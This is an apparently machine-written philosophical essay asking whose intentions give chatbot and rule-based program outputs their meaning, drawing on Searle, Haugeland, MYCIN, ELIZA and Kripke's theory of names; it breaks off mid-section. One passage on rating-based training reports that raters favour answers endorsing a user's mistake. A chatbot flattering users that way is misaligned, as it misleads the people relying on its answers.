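# Whose intentions could give an AI system's outputs and internal states their meaning

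## What derived content is and where human intentions enter an AI system

Derived content is content that a thing has only because of people's intentions or practices. Content here means what a sentence, a symbol or an internal state is about or says, so that it can be true or false, accurate or inaccurate. Speaks (2007), in *Intentionality*, gives the example of a map of South Bend, Indiana, on which a curving blue stripe is about the St. Joseph River. The stripe is about the river only because cartographers drew it to stand for the river and people read it that way. If they had agreed that blue stripes mark bus routes, the same stripe would represent a bus route, and do so inaccurately.

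Original content, by contrast, does not depend on anyone else's intentions. Most philosophers think a person's thoughts have it. For example, a walker's belief that the river is high is about the river, though nobody decided that it should be. Philosophers mostly discuss these two kinds of content as original and derived "intentionality", an old technical term for aboutness. The term has no special tie to intentions in the everyday sense of aims and plans, which, as Speaks warns, are only one of many kinds of mental state that are about something.

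A chatbot's outputs appear to have content, and so do the numbers stored inside a chess program. If that content is derived, it must come from people's intentions, but it is hard to say whose. Candidates include the programmers, the people who wrote the text the system learned from, the developers who set the goal of its training, and the users and readers of its outputs.

### Road signs and thermometers

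A road sign gets its content from more people than a map does. In much of Europe, the number 50 in a red circle marks a speed limit because traffic authorities adopted the design and drivers learned it. The sign has that meaning even if the worker who put it up wasn't thinking about speed limits. So derived content need not come from whoever physically produced the object, and it can depend on a shared practice as well as on one person's plan.

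A thermometer also has a physical link to what it measures, since alcohol climbs the tube as the air warms, whether or not anyone looks. But errors suggest that this link alone doesn't give the reading its content. Suppose some of the alcohol leaks out and the column stands at 5 degrees on a 20-degree day. The column still behaves as physics predicts, because its height follows exactly from the temperature and the leak together. The reading is wrong because people made the instrument to show the temperature alone.

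Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, make the same point with a drinks machine that accepts American quarters. Certain worthless metal slugs also trip its mechanism, by the same physical laws. Physics alone doesn't determine whether the machine detects quarters and sometimes errs, or detects quarters-or-slugs and never errs. On the view they set out, the shared intention of the people who designed, built, own and use the machine determines this. Other philosophers have proposed that causes or biological functions can fix content without anyone's intention, but Speaks presents those theories as accounts of the original content of minds.

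Dennett and Haugeland themselves doubt the contrast between derived and underived aboutness. They call the conviction that no artifact could have the sort of aboutness people have a "persuasive theme" and not really an argument, and they think the most promising theories of the mind deny that human thoughts have any special underived aboutness. But their doubt is about people, and it hardly affects the drinks machine, whose content is derived on either view.

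### Searle on tools and Haugeland on making sense

In *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980), John Searle, a philosopher of language and mind, applies this idea to computers. He asks why people say that a thermostat perceives a change in temperature, or that an adding machine knows how to add. He answers that "our tools are extensions of our purposes", so people find it natural to describe tools metaphorically, in terms that fit only people.

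Searle's "Minds, Brains, and Programs" presents a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows English rules for matching Chinese characters with other Chinese characters. The slips he hands out read like a native speaker's replies, and the people outside call them answers to questions about a story, but to him the characters are squiggles. Searle concludes that whatever content a computer appears to have is in the minds of the people who program it and the users who send in the input and interpret the output.

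This is stricter than the idea of derived content requires. For Searle, the symbols in a computer do not symbolise anything, whereas on the derived view they do, because people give them meaning, as they do the blue stripe. Searle also lists programmers, users and interpreters as sources of that meaning without ranking them, and Dennett and Haugeland do the same with designers, builders, owners and users. The lack of ranking does no harm with a drinks machine, because everyone concerned wants it to take quarters. But the people who build, offer and use a chatbot may never have met and may want quite different things from it, so it matters whose intentions give its symbols meaning.

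Haugeland (1981), in *Semantic engines*, treats a computer as an automatic formal system, which rearranges tokens (individual marks) by rules that don't depend on what the tokens stand for. Interpreting such a system means finding a single way of reading its tokens under which its outputs "consistently make reasonable sense", given its inputs and its other outputs.

His illustration is an imaginary machine that prints strings of digits and arithmetical signs. The strings are gibberish when read in the ordinary way. But they use fifteen different marks, and there are more than a trillion ways to assign meanings to those marks, even if we only rearrange their ordinary meanings. Here are three of the strings under two of these assignments.

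| String printed | Under one scheme | Under another scheme |
|---|---|---|
| = 5 = 1 ÷ | 9 ÷ 9 = 8 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| 7 1 ÷ 9 2 × | 1 = 83 + 7 | 9 = 27 ÷ 3 |
| = ÷ 3 − 1 − 8 | 98 − 6 = 62 | 12 × 4 = 48 |

Both schemes produce equations, but only those in the right-hand column are true. Haugeland argues that this makes the right-hand scheme more than a matter of taste, because it lets a person learn about numbers from the machine and predict the machine's marks from arithmetic. For example, if a string begins 7 4 0 1, which reads "9 − 6 =", the next mark should be ×, the mark for three. An occasional false equation would not undermine the reading, since we could treat it as a meaningful mistake. But if the equations were constantly and randomly false, the marks would stop making sense.

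Outside arithmetic, the standard for a good reading is vaguer. If a system is asked for the capital of Illinois, the output "It is Chicago" is wrong but makes sense, while an irrelevant truth about addition makes less sense. Haugeland concedes that he knows of no satisfactory philosophical account of making sense. His condition also doesn't mention anyone's intention, so a reading can meet it without anyone having given the outputs that meaning. He separately discusses the claim that a computer's tokens, like smoke signals and writing, mean something only because people give them meaning. He reports it as one ground for denying that machines understand, but doesn't settle whether it is right.

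### One sentence written by a hand and by the wind

Suppose a woman writes "Shakespeare was born in 1564" in the sand on a beach. Further along, the wind has by chance left grooves of exactly the same shape. Both sets of marks can be read as a true English sentence, but only the woman's seem to be about Shakespeare.

The image comes from Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, who apply it to a toy program that picks single words at random from a body of human text. Very occasionally, the program would output the Shakespeare sentence. In their judgement, each word would still refer, because the program copied it from somebody's meaningful use, but the sentence as a whole would mean nothing, because only luck put the words in that order. Someone might resist this intuition, since a passer-by could get a correct date from the wind's grooves.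 Still, the case is a useful baseline, because anyone who holds that a chatbot's sentence about Shakespeare has content must explain how it differs from the wind's.

### What is said and what is meant

The woman's sentence has a literal meaning, which is the meaning the conventions of its language give it in its context. She may also have meant something by it, perhaps to settle a bet with a friend. What a person intends to get across by producing a sentence is called speaker meaning. The course notes *Kripke on Donnellan* illustrate the difference with the philosopher Saul Kripke's example of one burglar telling another, "The cops are around the corner." His words mean that the police are nearby, but he means that the two of them should leave at once. Speaker meaning is also different from ambiguity. As *Kripke on Donnellan* points out, the two possible senses of "bank" in "The cops are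 inside the bank" belong to the word and do not depend on what a speaker hints at.

Questions about chatbots tend to conflate what a sentence means with what a speaker means by it. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, take the case of a user who asks Claude, a chatbot made by the company Anthropic, for the capital of Spain and gets the output "Madrid is the capital of Spain". Whether that sentence has its ordinary English meaning and is true is a separate question from whether Claude means anything by it, which they leave aside. Lederman and Mahowald similarly separate what an agent refers to from what a particular written word refers to. The distinction also matters when asking whose intentions could give the output its meaning. Nobody at Anthropic meant to tell this user about Madrid, but the sentence could still have a literal meaning, and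 people at the company could still have had a part in giving it one.

The relation between literal meaning and speaker meaning is disputed. One tradition, which Speaks describes, explains an expression's literal meaning in a community in terms of what its speakers mean, or would mean, when they use it. Critics reply that people also use language in silent thought, and that ordinary conversation often goes well without the elaborate intentions the theory requires. Some hold that conventions are enough to give a particular sentence its meaning, with no individual's intention behind it.

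The content of a system's outputs is also distinct from the content of its internal states. Dennett and Haugeland describe an encyclopedia that somebody has loaded into a computer so that it answers typed questions. Its answers are outputs, in a language that many people share. They also describe a chess computer, some of whose internal states stand for the current position on the board. Ordinary users never see those states. A programmer may have decided that the number 3 in a certain memory cell stands for a bishop, but in a system that learned its own internal patterns, nobody may have decided what they stand for. An intention that settles what the outputs mean could therefore leave the meaning of the internal states entirely open.

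### How people build and use the two kinds of system

In a rule-based program, a programmer chooses the symbols, decides what they should stand for, and writes rules by hand for turning one arrangement of symbols into another. An early example is ELIZA, which the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum built in the 1960s as a caricature of a psychotherapist. Stone and Stojnić explain that it turned whatever the user typed into a suggestive follow-up question by applying simple patterns. One such rule might turn a statement that begins "I am" into a question that begins "How long have you been". A design intention is a maker's intention about what a system's outputs or parts should stand for or do, and Weizenbaum's bears directly on each rule. The user supplies the subject of the conversation and reads the result.

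Building a current chatbot takes more steps and involves more people. Developers first collect a huge amount of text, mostly written by humans. The writers had very specific intentions. For example, a biographer who wrote that Shakespeare was born in 1564 meant to tell readers about that particular poet. The developers' intentions at this stage mostly concern which kinds of text to include.

The developers next run a procedure that adjusts the many numbers inside the model so that it gets better at predicting the next word of the collected text. People choose the quantity to improve, called the training objective, but the procedure sets each number. The result is a base model, which can continue a text plausibly but has not been trained on what people want from it.

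Training on human ratings usually follows. People compare or score sample outputs, and the developers adjust the model towards the kind of output that raters prefer. A rater can have an intention about one particular answer, but that intention doesn't always concern whether the answer is true. Stone and Stojnić note that raters without expert knowledge often favour a response that supports a user's mistake over one that corrects it.

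The company that offers the chatbot to the public, its deployer, can then write standing instructions that the system receives with each conversation. The deployer might restrict the chatbot to questions about English literature, or ask for short answers. The deployer's intention covers a class of outputs, but the deployer usually foresees none of them in detail.

Then a user types a prompt, such as "When was Shakespeare born?", meaning the poet. The model assigns probabilities to possible next words, the software picks one, often partly at random, and the cycle repeats until the reply is complete. Human intention plays no part in any single pick. Finally someone reads the reply, usually the user but sometimes a person who receives it second-hand, and takes it to be in English and about the poet.

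Long-gone authors at the start of the process and the user at the end have intentions about this man and this date. The people in between, who have the most control over the system, mostly form intentions about kinds of output.

### Four tests for a candidate source

Four questions apply to each of these people. They are based on the assumption that someone's intention gives an AI system's outputs and internal states their meaning. Those who think conventions are enough reject this assumption, but even on their view the answers show how much each person contributes.

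The intention test is whether the person had a relevant intention, meaning one about what a symbol stands for or what a sentence is to convey. The wind fails because it has no intentions. An engineer's intention to finish a training run by Friday also fails, because it is not about either of these things.

One test is whether the intention was specific enough to settle what this output means. The cartographer's intention passes because she meant this stripe to stand for that river. Someone who wanted Haugeland's fifteen marks to stand for the digits and signs of arithmetic, without deciding which mark stood for which, would leave more than a trillion readings open. The test is likely to be difficult to pass for anyone whose decisions cover many outputs at once.

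*Does a causal or social link run from the intention to this output?* Suppose a man on the beach wishes that the words "Shakespeare was born in 1564" would appear in the sand, and the wind happens to form them. His intention matches the words exactly but has no connection to the marks. A link can run through machinery that has no intentions, as when a photocopier reproduces an author's page, or through a community whose use of a name goes back to its bearer. But not every cause counts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of a mental symbol for dogs that a blow to the head might also trigger. Nobody wants to say that the symbol therefore means a blow to the head. The link test therefore requires a connection that passes on the content, and philosophers disagree about which connections do.

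An intention that gives an output its meaning must leave room for the output to be wrong. The makers of a drinks machine meant it to detect quarters, so it makes a mistake when it accepts a slug. Similarly, a user who wants to know when Shakespeare was born sets a standard that "Shakespeare was born in 1654" fails to meet. A reader who decides to interpret every output in whatever way makes it true sets no standard, so this intention fails the requirement, however sincere it is.

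## Programmers of rule-based systems

Among the candidate sources of meaning, the programmer of a rule-based system has the closest control over what the system prints. One example is software that turns weather data into a written forecast, which Stone and Stojnić group with bank form letters and railway status signs as automatic text whose meaning people can easily trace to the system's design.

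Suppose a programmer writes a small rule-based forecasting program. A simulation of the atmosphere supplies the numbers 25 and 225 for a town at 3 p.m. She decides that the first stands for the wind's speed in knots and the second for the direction it blows from, in degrees clockwise from north. She then writes rules that fit those decisions. One picks "strong" for speeds between 22 and 33, and another picks "south-westerly" for directions close to 225. She also writes a sentence with gaps for the strength, direction and time of day. The program fills the gaps and prints "Strong south-westerly winds by mid-afternoon."

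The computer would run just as smoothly if she had paired 225 with "northerly". Her pairing is right only because of what the number and the word mean. Her decisions alone give the numbers their meaning, but the words already have theirs in the English she shares with her readers. She passes the intention test for both, since she intends the numbers to stand for something and the sentence to convey something. She also passes the link test, because she wrote every step that leads from the numbers to the printed words.

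### One intention for many cases

The programmer has never thought about this afternoon's wind in this town, and she may have retired before the program prints the sentence. Lederman and Mahowald describe the same situation with a very precise thermometer. It may show a temperature nobody has ever thought about, say 21.38472 degrees, yet the reading seems to be about that temperature. They attribute this to the maker's general intention, when building the instrument, that whatever number it shows should stand for the corresponding temperature.

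A general intention can pass the specificity test because it can cover many cases and still determine what each one means. The thermometer maker's intention, for example, determines what every possible reading stands for, including 21.38472.

Names are harder, because people share them. In *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, the philosopher Samuel Wheeler imagines sharing an e-mail account with his son, who is also named Samuel. Both get messages from Bank of America that begin "Message for SAMUEL" and offer a chance to shop for a car. Two of these messages could be identical, with one meant for the father and the other for the son, even though nobody at the bank has either man in mind. Wheeler explains that he meant himself when he filled in the bank's form, and the bank's computer generated his messages from it.

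The programmer presumably intends, in general, that a name printed from a customer's record should stand for that customer. This intention doesn't mention either Samuel. The message is about the father because it came from his record, and the record is his because he once wrote "Samuel" on a form and meant himself. So the programmer can't supply the whole meaning of the message, which also depends on the customer's intention and on the employees who keep the records accurate. Wheeler treats this as a case of what Searle calls collective intentionality, in which people hold an intention together as members of a joint project. The bank and its customers share a standing intention that these names pick out particular people, even when none of them is thinking about it.

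Stone and Stojnić raise a similar puzzle about the word "you" in a bank's form letter, which refers to a customer the letter's designers never met. They point out that the puzzle doesn't depend on computers, since a billboard with the words "Jesus loves you" also addresses strangers.

Nickel (2013), in *Artificial Speech and Its Authors*, thinks designers contribute less to the content of a program's output as programs become more complicated. A thermometer's designer can predict its reading from the temperature, but no engineer could easily predict the directions Google Maps gives from Amsterdam to Irkutsk. Nickel concludes that the content of these directions is due to the computer system and that nobody can trace it directly to an engineer.

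He is right about why this particular instruction appears, but its meaning is a separate matter. The designers decided which phrase should express a left turn, and the people who compiled the map data decided which entry stood for which street. Those decisions settle the meaning of step 110, even though nobody foresaw that step. Chatbot developers don't assign phrases to facts in this way, so this defence of the designer doesn't automatically apply to them.

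### A medical rule without its names

In 1972, researchers at Stanford began work on MYCIN, a program that advised physicians on bacterial infections. They wrote its medical knowledge as rules in the programming language LISP, and the program could translate the rules into English. The table below shows one rule with three conditions and a conclusion. In the right-hand column, an arbitrary code replaces each name.

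| Part | As the program stores it | In English | With arbitrary codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | SAME CNTXT GRAM GRAMNEG | The organism's Gram stain is negative | G01 G02 G03 G04 |
| Condition | SAME CNTXT MORPH ROD | It has the shape of a rod | G01 G02 G05 G06 |
| Condition | SAME CNTXT AIR ANAEROBIC | It is anaerobic | G01 G02 G07 G08 |
| Conclusion | CONCLUDE CNTXT IDENTITY BACTEROIDES TALLY .6 | There is suggestive evidence (.6) that it is Bacteroides | G09 G02 G10 G11 G12 .6 |

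The Gram stain is a dye test that divides bacteria into two broad groups, and anaerobic bacteria grow without oxygen. CNTXT is a placeholder for whichever organism is being discussed, so the rule expresses a general intention, as the thermometer's scale does. SAME compares a recorded finding with the value in the rule, and CONCLUDE records a new finding. The .6 is a certainty factor, which *Details of the Consultation System* describes as a number from −1 to +1 that adjusts the strength of an inference. If a physician is certain of the stain and the shape but gives "anaerobic" a certainty of .8, MYCIN multiplies the lowest of the three certainties, .8, by .6, which gives evidence of .48 for Bacteroides.

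A rule like this could have at least two human sources. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* describes "knowledge engineering" as mapping an expert's knowledge into a program. It distinguishes the expert from the knowledge engineer, who helps to formulate and encode that knowledge, though some tools let experts do this themselves. The expert, a physician, wants to claim that bacteria with these features are often Bacteroides. The engineer's intentions are about the program's symbols, for example that GRAM should stand for the result of the stain.

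If the engineer had typed AEROBIC by mistake, the rule would have stood for a claim about organisms that grow with oxygen, which the physician never made and would reject. This suggests that the encoded rule gets its meaning from the engineer's scheme, while the physician's intention determines whether it is the rule the physician wanted.

The program omits some of the physician's thinking. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* argues that such associations between findings and diagnoses condense an underlying model of disease, and that justifying them requires going back to that model. The physician may know why these features go together in Bacteroides, but the rule contains only the association and a number.

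Names such as GRAM and ROD are there for human readers. If the engineers replaced each name with its own code throughout the program, as in the right-hand column, MYCIN would reason exactly as before. Would G03 still stand for the Gram stain?

G03 would still stand for the Gram stain if the engineers kept a list of which code replaced which name, because they would still intend it to. It probably would even if they lost the list, as long as they left the program's printed questions unchanged. A physician who answered the question about the Gram stain would supply the value stored under G03, so the symbol would keep its link to real stains.

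Now suppose someone also replaces the printed questions and answers with codes, and a stranger finds the program with no record of its makers. The stranger has only a pattern, in which three items together support a fourth to degree .6. Hundreds of such rules would narrow down the possible readings, as the true equations did for Haugeland's marks, and a bacteriologist might even guess the subject. But rules about engine faults could in principle have the same pattern. If the program is still about bacteria, that is because of what its makers decided, and nothing the stranger can inspect records that decision.

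In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), the computer scientist Drew McDermott warned his colleagues about the names they gave to parts of their programs. He complained that a researcher who calls the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND has assumed what the program was supposed to show. He advised calling the loop G0034 instead and seeing whether the researcher could still convince anyone that it did some part of understanding.

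In MYCIN, the warning matters more for CONCLUDE than for GRAM. An engineer can decide that GRAM stands for stain results, provided that the rest of the program uses it accordingly. But an engineer can't make a procedure draw conclusions by naming it CONCLUDE. If the procedure were called G09, it would still store an item with a number attached, and whether this amounts to concluding anything depends on what the program does.

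### ELIZA and its users' words

ELIZA, Weizenbaum's imitation psychotherapist, is a harder case because its author wrote only part of each reply. Suppose a user types "I am unhappy with my sister". A rule for statements that begin "I am" copies the rest of the sentence, changes "my" to "your", and prints "How long have you been unhappy with your sister?" Weizenbaum wrote the opening words and the user supplied the rest. The result is an ordinary English question about a woman Weizenbaum had never heard of. As in the bank's message to Samuel, a general intention helps give the output its meaning, because changing "my" to "your" keeps the phrase referring to the person the user meant.

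But Weizenbaum assigned no meanings to the words that pass through the gap. The forecasting program prints "strong" because a number that stands for the wind's speed is high. ELIZA's rule copies "unhappy" whatever the word means, and would copy a made-up word too. If the user typed "I am, to be honest, fine", the rule would print "How long have you been, to be honest, fine?" Weizenbaum's intention therefore passes the specificity test only for the words he wrote. The copied words must get their meaning from the user's intention, and if she typed a nonsense word, she gave it no meaning.

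Users found much more in ELIZA's replies than either of these. According to Stone and Stojnić, Weizenbaum reported that people who played along felt very much as if they were talking with a sympathetic human being. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter later used the term "ELIZA effect" for people's tendency to credit a program that uses ordinary language with far more complicated abilities than it has. Weizenbaum denied that ELIZA understood anyone.

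The question "How long have you been unhappy with your sister?" had its usual literal meaning, and a user could answer it sensibly. But she was wrong if she thought somebody was asking. Weizenbaum didn't want to know about her sister, and the program had no wishes at all, so the question had no speaker meaning.

Lederman and Mahowald argue that a person who talks to ELIZA for an hour and then insists that it has beliefs and desires would be mistaken. They argue that this holds even on a generous theory, on which anything has beliefs if assuming so explains its behaviour well, because treating ELIZA as a lookup table predicts its blunders better. This counts against the reply that ELIZA in some sense understands people if enough of them think it does. The person's mistake doesn't depend on Weizenbaum's denial either, since ELIZA would have blundered in the same way if he had boasted that it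 understood everyone.

### Bugs and programmers who disagree

Suppose the weather programmer mixes up her own convention and pairs 225 with "north-easterly" because the wind is blowing towards the north-east. The program then prints "Strong north-easterly winds by mid-afternoon". The forecast still means that the winds will be north-easterly, even though it would be true if it meant south-westerly. It is false because she meant it to match the simulation and it doesn't, so her intention passes the error test.

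False outputs can be deliberate rather than the result of a bug. Nickel imagines a coffee retailer that pays the engineers of a car navigation system to misstate the fastest route, so that drivers pass its shops. The engineers no longer intend the directions to be true, but they still intend drivers to understand "the fastest route" in its ordinary sense, since otherwise the trick wouldn't work. So programmers can intend an output to have a particular meaning without intending it to be accurate.

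Most software has many authors, and they don't always agree about what a number stands for. In 1999, NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter spacecraft after one program gave the effect of thruster firings in pound-force seconds and another read the same figures as newton-seconds. If the people who wrote the first program determined what the figures meant, the figures were accurate and the second program misused them, but if the people who wrote the second program did, the figures were too small by a factor of more than four. The written specification required metric units, and by that standard the figures were wrong. A team can give a symbol a definite meaning without having a single author, as long as its members have agreed on something that settles the matter.

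Agreements can also change without anyone announcing it. Suppose a mistake has made a variable called MAX_TEMP hold each day's minimum temperature for ten years, and later programmers noticed and wrote all their rules accordingly. By the first author's intention, nearly every value is wrong, but the later programmers' practice makes the values right and only the name misleading. Most people maintaining the program would probably side with the practice. If so, a design intention doesn't permanently fix a symbol's content, which gradually comes to depend on the people who keep using the symbol instead of the person who introduced it.

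### Speaking for someone else

Nickel proposes that programs like these can be proxy speakers, which speak on behalf of a person or company. He compares them with an eight-year-old girl whose father sends her to buy flour and leaves the details to her. She needs to speak well enough for the errand, but if someone asks why she bought the flour, her father is the one to answer. Similarly, Nickel thinks a program can give an utterance its content and form, while its force (whether it counts as an assertion, a promise, a warning or something else) comes from whoever is responsible for the program.

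His main concern is that otherwise nobody might be responsible. For example, an airline's ticket-selling system might miss a recent price rise, and the airline might say that the sales weren't binding because they didn't reflect its intentions. A judge would have to decide whether the airline had made a promise, but not what the printed fare meant. The airline objects because the fare meant a price it no longer wanted to charge. So the proxy view mostly explains who is responsible for an output, and assumes that the output has content.

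Green and Michel (2022), in *What Might Machines Mean?*, imagine a traffic system that photographs speeding drivers and automatically sends each one a letter demanding 50 euros. They say that the letter "verbally signals" that the driver owes the money, because the system is designed to convey the information its sentences encode. But they doubt that the system asserts this, because it has nothing like objectives of its own. They think a more sophisticated machine could perform genuine speech acts as a proxy, such as a police robot that questions drivers and decides whether to fine them.

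Green and Michel's formal argument is hard to reconcile with this doubt. One premise is that a machine performs speech acts whenever it signals as a proxy and stays within the commitments of the body it represents. Their example of a machine that signals in this way is the traffic system, so the premise seems to imply that it performs speech acts after all. It may be simpler to say that the municipality makes the assertion through the system, as it might with a printed notice. In any case, Green and Michel don't doubt that the letter conveys that the driver owes 50 euros.

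Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, object that in a typical conversation with a chatbot, nobody clearly stands behind its words as the father stands behind Lisa's. This objection is weak for the traffic letter and the bank's message, since an institution sends both and endorses whatever the system prints. It is stronger for ELIZA, since nobody was using the program to ask about the user's sister. The question still had its ordinary meaning, so an output can have content without being anyone's proxy speech.

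They also use an argument by Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn, who distinguish two sorts of proxy. Someone who reads out another person's script is only a conduit for that person's assertion. Someone who is free to interpret and speak for another person makes their own assertions about what that person believes, and so needs the mental capacities that assertion requires. Williams and Bayne think chatbots fit neither description well, because the conduit role is too limited and the freer role raises the same doubts about machine minds. They add that the conduit view would also count talking clocks and thermometers as proxies.

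The outputs of a rule-based program can easily get their meaning from its programmers' intentions. A talking clock that announces "ten past four" needs no beliefs about the time, because its makers chose the words and arranged for them to match the hour. If the clock runs slow, it is wrong by the standard they set.

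## Authors of the text a model is trained on

Nobody chose the words of a chatbot's reply in the way that a talking clock's makers chose "ten past four", but the people who wrote its training text usually meant something definite by their words. For example, a biographer who gave 1564 as the year of Shakespeare's birth easily passes the tests of intention, specificity and error. The link between her intention and the chatbot's output is more doubtful, because training may carry over what she meant or only the form of her words.

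### How a name passes from person to person

People often talk about things they know almost nothing about. In *Naming and Necessity* (1980), Saul Kripke gave a well-known explanation of how they can do this. He argued against an older view that a name stands for whatever best fits the information a speaker associates with it.

In inherited reference, a name stands for something because its user took it over from earlier uses that already stood for it. In Kripke's picture, parents name a baby and use the name with their friends, who use it with other people, and so on. In his example, a man who hears Richard Feynman's name in a marketplace can go on to talk about Feynman even if he knows only that Feynman is a famous physicist and would have trouble telling him apart from Murray Gell-Mann, another famous physicist. The man's word stands for Feynman because a chain of uses leads back to Feynman.

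Koch's *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* divides this picture into two parts. Someone must first give the bearer its name, either by pointing ("let's call her Ada") or by a description ("let's call whoever built this bridge Ada"). Other people can then take over the name, provided they intend to use it as the person they heard it from did. Kripke illustrates this condition by imagining that he hears the name "Napoleon" and decides it would be a nice name for his pet aardvark. He got the name from people who were talking about the emperor, but he has not joined their chain because he doesn't intend to use the name as they did.

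A language model seems to meet only half of this condition. It got the name "Shakespeare" from people who were writing about the poet, but if it has no intentions, it can't intend to use the name as they did.

### Photocopiers and small language models

Lederman and Mahowald argue that meaning can pass to a machine's output even if the machine has no intentions. They develop an idea from the psychologist Alison Gopnik, who compares language models to libraries and printing presses, which pass on what people wrote without having beliefs or aims of their own.

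They start with the example of a photocopier. When a biographer writes "Shakespeare", her word stands for the poet, and so does the same word in every printed copy of her book and on a photocopy of the page. Even if a faulty photocopier copied the page by accident, the name on the copy would still stand for the poet. Since photocopiers don't intend anything, Kripke's condition seems to apply to people who take up a name and not to copies of what they write.

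But a language model rarely copies whole pages. Lederman and Mahowald therefore consider several simpler programs that rearrange text to different degrees. A tiny body of text makes the differences easy to see. Suppose three people each wrote one sentence:

- Shakespeare wrote plays
- Marlowe wrote plays
- Austen wrote novels

A single-word model draws each word at random, in proportion to how often it occurs. These sentences contain nine words, of which three are "wrote" and two are "plays". If the model prints three words, the chance that they are "Shakespeare wrote plays" is 1/9 × 3/9 × 2/9 = 6/729, or about 0.8%. It is more than four times as likely to print "wrote wrote wrote".

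A two-word model chooses each word based on the word before it. One sentence in three starts with "Shakespeare", "wrote" always follows "Shakespeare", and "plays" follows "wrote" two times out of three. So the chance of "Shakespeare wrote plays" is 1/3 × 1 × 2/3 = 2/9.

A three-word model looks at the two previous words. With sentences this short it can only copy, because "Shakespeare wrote" always continues with "plays".

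| Sentence | In the text? | Single-word model | Two-word model | Three-word model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shakespeare wrote plays | Yes | 6/729 | 2/9 | 1/3 |
| Marlowe wrote plays | Yes | 6/729 | 2/9 | 1/3 |
| Austen wrote novels | Yes | 3/729 | 1/9 | 1/3 |
| Austen wrote plays | No | 6/729 | 2/9 | 0 |
| Shakespeare wrote novels | No | 3/729 | 1/9 | 0 |
| Marlowe wrote novels | No | 3/729 | 1/9 | 0 |

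The two-word model prints "Austen wrote plays" as often as "Shakespeare wrote plays", and twice as often as the sentence somebody actually wrote about Austen.

Lederman and Mahowald would say that the single-word model's words have meaning but its sentences don't, as in their Shakespeare example. The model can produce "Shakespeare wrote plays" in six ways, since it can pick any of three copies of "wrote" and either copy of "plays". In only one of these do all three words come from the same author's sentence. Even then, on their view, the sentence means nothing, because the words came out together by luck. In the photocopier accident, by contrast, chance decided which page the machine copied, but the machine itself kept the words in order.

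They are less certain about the two-word model. It reliably copies short phrases such as "Shakespeare wrote", but by the time it picks "plays", the name no longer affects its choice. It prints "Austen wrote plays" only for this reason. They conclude that its longer sentences should probably not count as meaningful, though an earlier version of their paper calls them "much more of a borderline case".

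### What holds a new sentence together

If a program's output had meaning only when it exactly copied human text, very little of what a chatbot prints would mean anything. So Lederman and Mahowald describe a program that replaces each name in a sentence with another, drawn at random from its text. Given "Shakespeare was born in 1564", it might print "Plato was born in 1564". They think this sentence is about Plato, even though it is false and perhaps nobody has ever written or thought it. The name comes from people who wrote about Plato, and the form comes from the sentence about Shakespeare, because the program reliably preserves it.

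A new sentence therefore needs two links to human text, one through its words and one through the way they are combined. Grammar alone can't be the second link, because swapping words for others of the same grammatical kind can produce nonsense such as "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail". Lederman and Mahowald propose intelligibility instead. A string of words is intelligible in English if someone could understand it in line with the conventions of English. An intelligible sentence doesn't have to be true, so a chatbot can print one that gives the wrong year for Shakespeare's birth.

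The wind's grooves in the sand are intelligible too, so Lederman and Mahowald also require that the model's output be intelligible because the text it learned from was. They call this causal sensitivity to intelligibility. Their rough test is whether the model would reliably print intelligible text if it had learned from intelligible text, and gibberish if it had learned from gibberish. They think current models pass this test.

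They warn that passing this test is neither necessary nor sufficient for causal sensitivity, and the three sentences about writers show why it isn't sufficient. The two-word model passes easily, since all six sentences it can print are intelligible and a scrambled text would give it scrambled output. But it passes only because the three sentences have the same structure. If a fourth person had written "Novels made Austen famous", the model could print "Novels made Austen wrote plays", because "wrote" also follows "Austen" in the text. Current models stay intelligible despite enormously varied training text because they take far more of the preceding words into account. This is better evidence that they are sensitive to intelligibility than merely passing the test.

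Authors contribute less to a new sentence than the comparison with a photocopier suggests. If a current model prints "Austen wrote plays", the name may stand for the novelist because people who wrote about her meant her, but perhaps none of them meant to say that she wrote plays. On Lederman and Mahowald's account, the sentence means this because its words form an intelligible whole, and intelligibility depends on the conventions of English. The name also doesn't come from any one biographer, as a photocopy comes from one page. Training adjusts the model's parameters slightly for every text that mentions Austen, and leaving one out would make hardly any difference.

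### Luke, Peano and the ants

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, defend a similar conclusion by starting from Kripke's chain. They imagine ants at a picnic whose tracks in the sand happen to look like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". They also imagine a text message with the same words from Luke, who is taking a logic class. Luke has read only one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, which wrongly said that Peano had proved this result, when Kurt Gödel had.

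The ants' tracks don't state anything, but Luke's message is a false statement about Peano. If "Peano" referred to whoever fits Luke's information, it would refer to Gödel and the message would be true. Luke differs from the ants because he belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. His experience and beliefs can't explain the difference, since he has no experience of Peano and his only substantial belief about him is false.

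Suppose a model learns from the sentence that Luke read and prints "Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic". Mandelkern and Linzen argue that the symbols the model receives have histories, which determine what the symbols stand for whether or not the receiver knows about them. This is their reply to a sceptic who might object that the model receives only strings of symbols, and that nobody could work out what these stand for from the strings alone. They also use an example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, in which most speakers can't tell an elm from a beech. If such a speaker points at an elm and says "This is a beech", the statement is false, because the speaker's word "beech" still stands for the trees that experts call beeches.

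This argument works for the model only if the model belongs to the community whose use of "Peano" goes back to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen consider whether it does the central question and don't claim a decisive answer. They think models look much closer to Luke than to the ants, since models interact with people in linguistically ordinary ways. But that is only a first indication, because the dispute is about whether a model that interacts this way is really using the language or only appears to be.

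The history of the name seems to me better evidence than the look of the conversation. The ants would have left the same tracks if Peano had never lived, but the model would not have printed his name in discussions of arithmetic unless people had written about him. This gives the model's output a connection to Peano that the ants' tracks lack, though it doesn't make the model a member of the community.

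### Whether training is only counting

Koch thinks a model's words can inherit reference even if the model has no mental states. People mostly use names automatically, so he thinks that on Kripke's picture, a speaker who has already picked up "Obama" needs no further intention to keep talking about Obama, as long as she doesn't decide to use the name differently.

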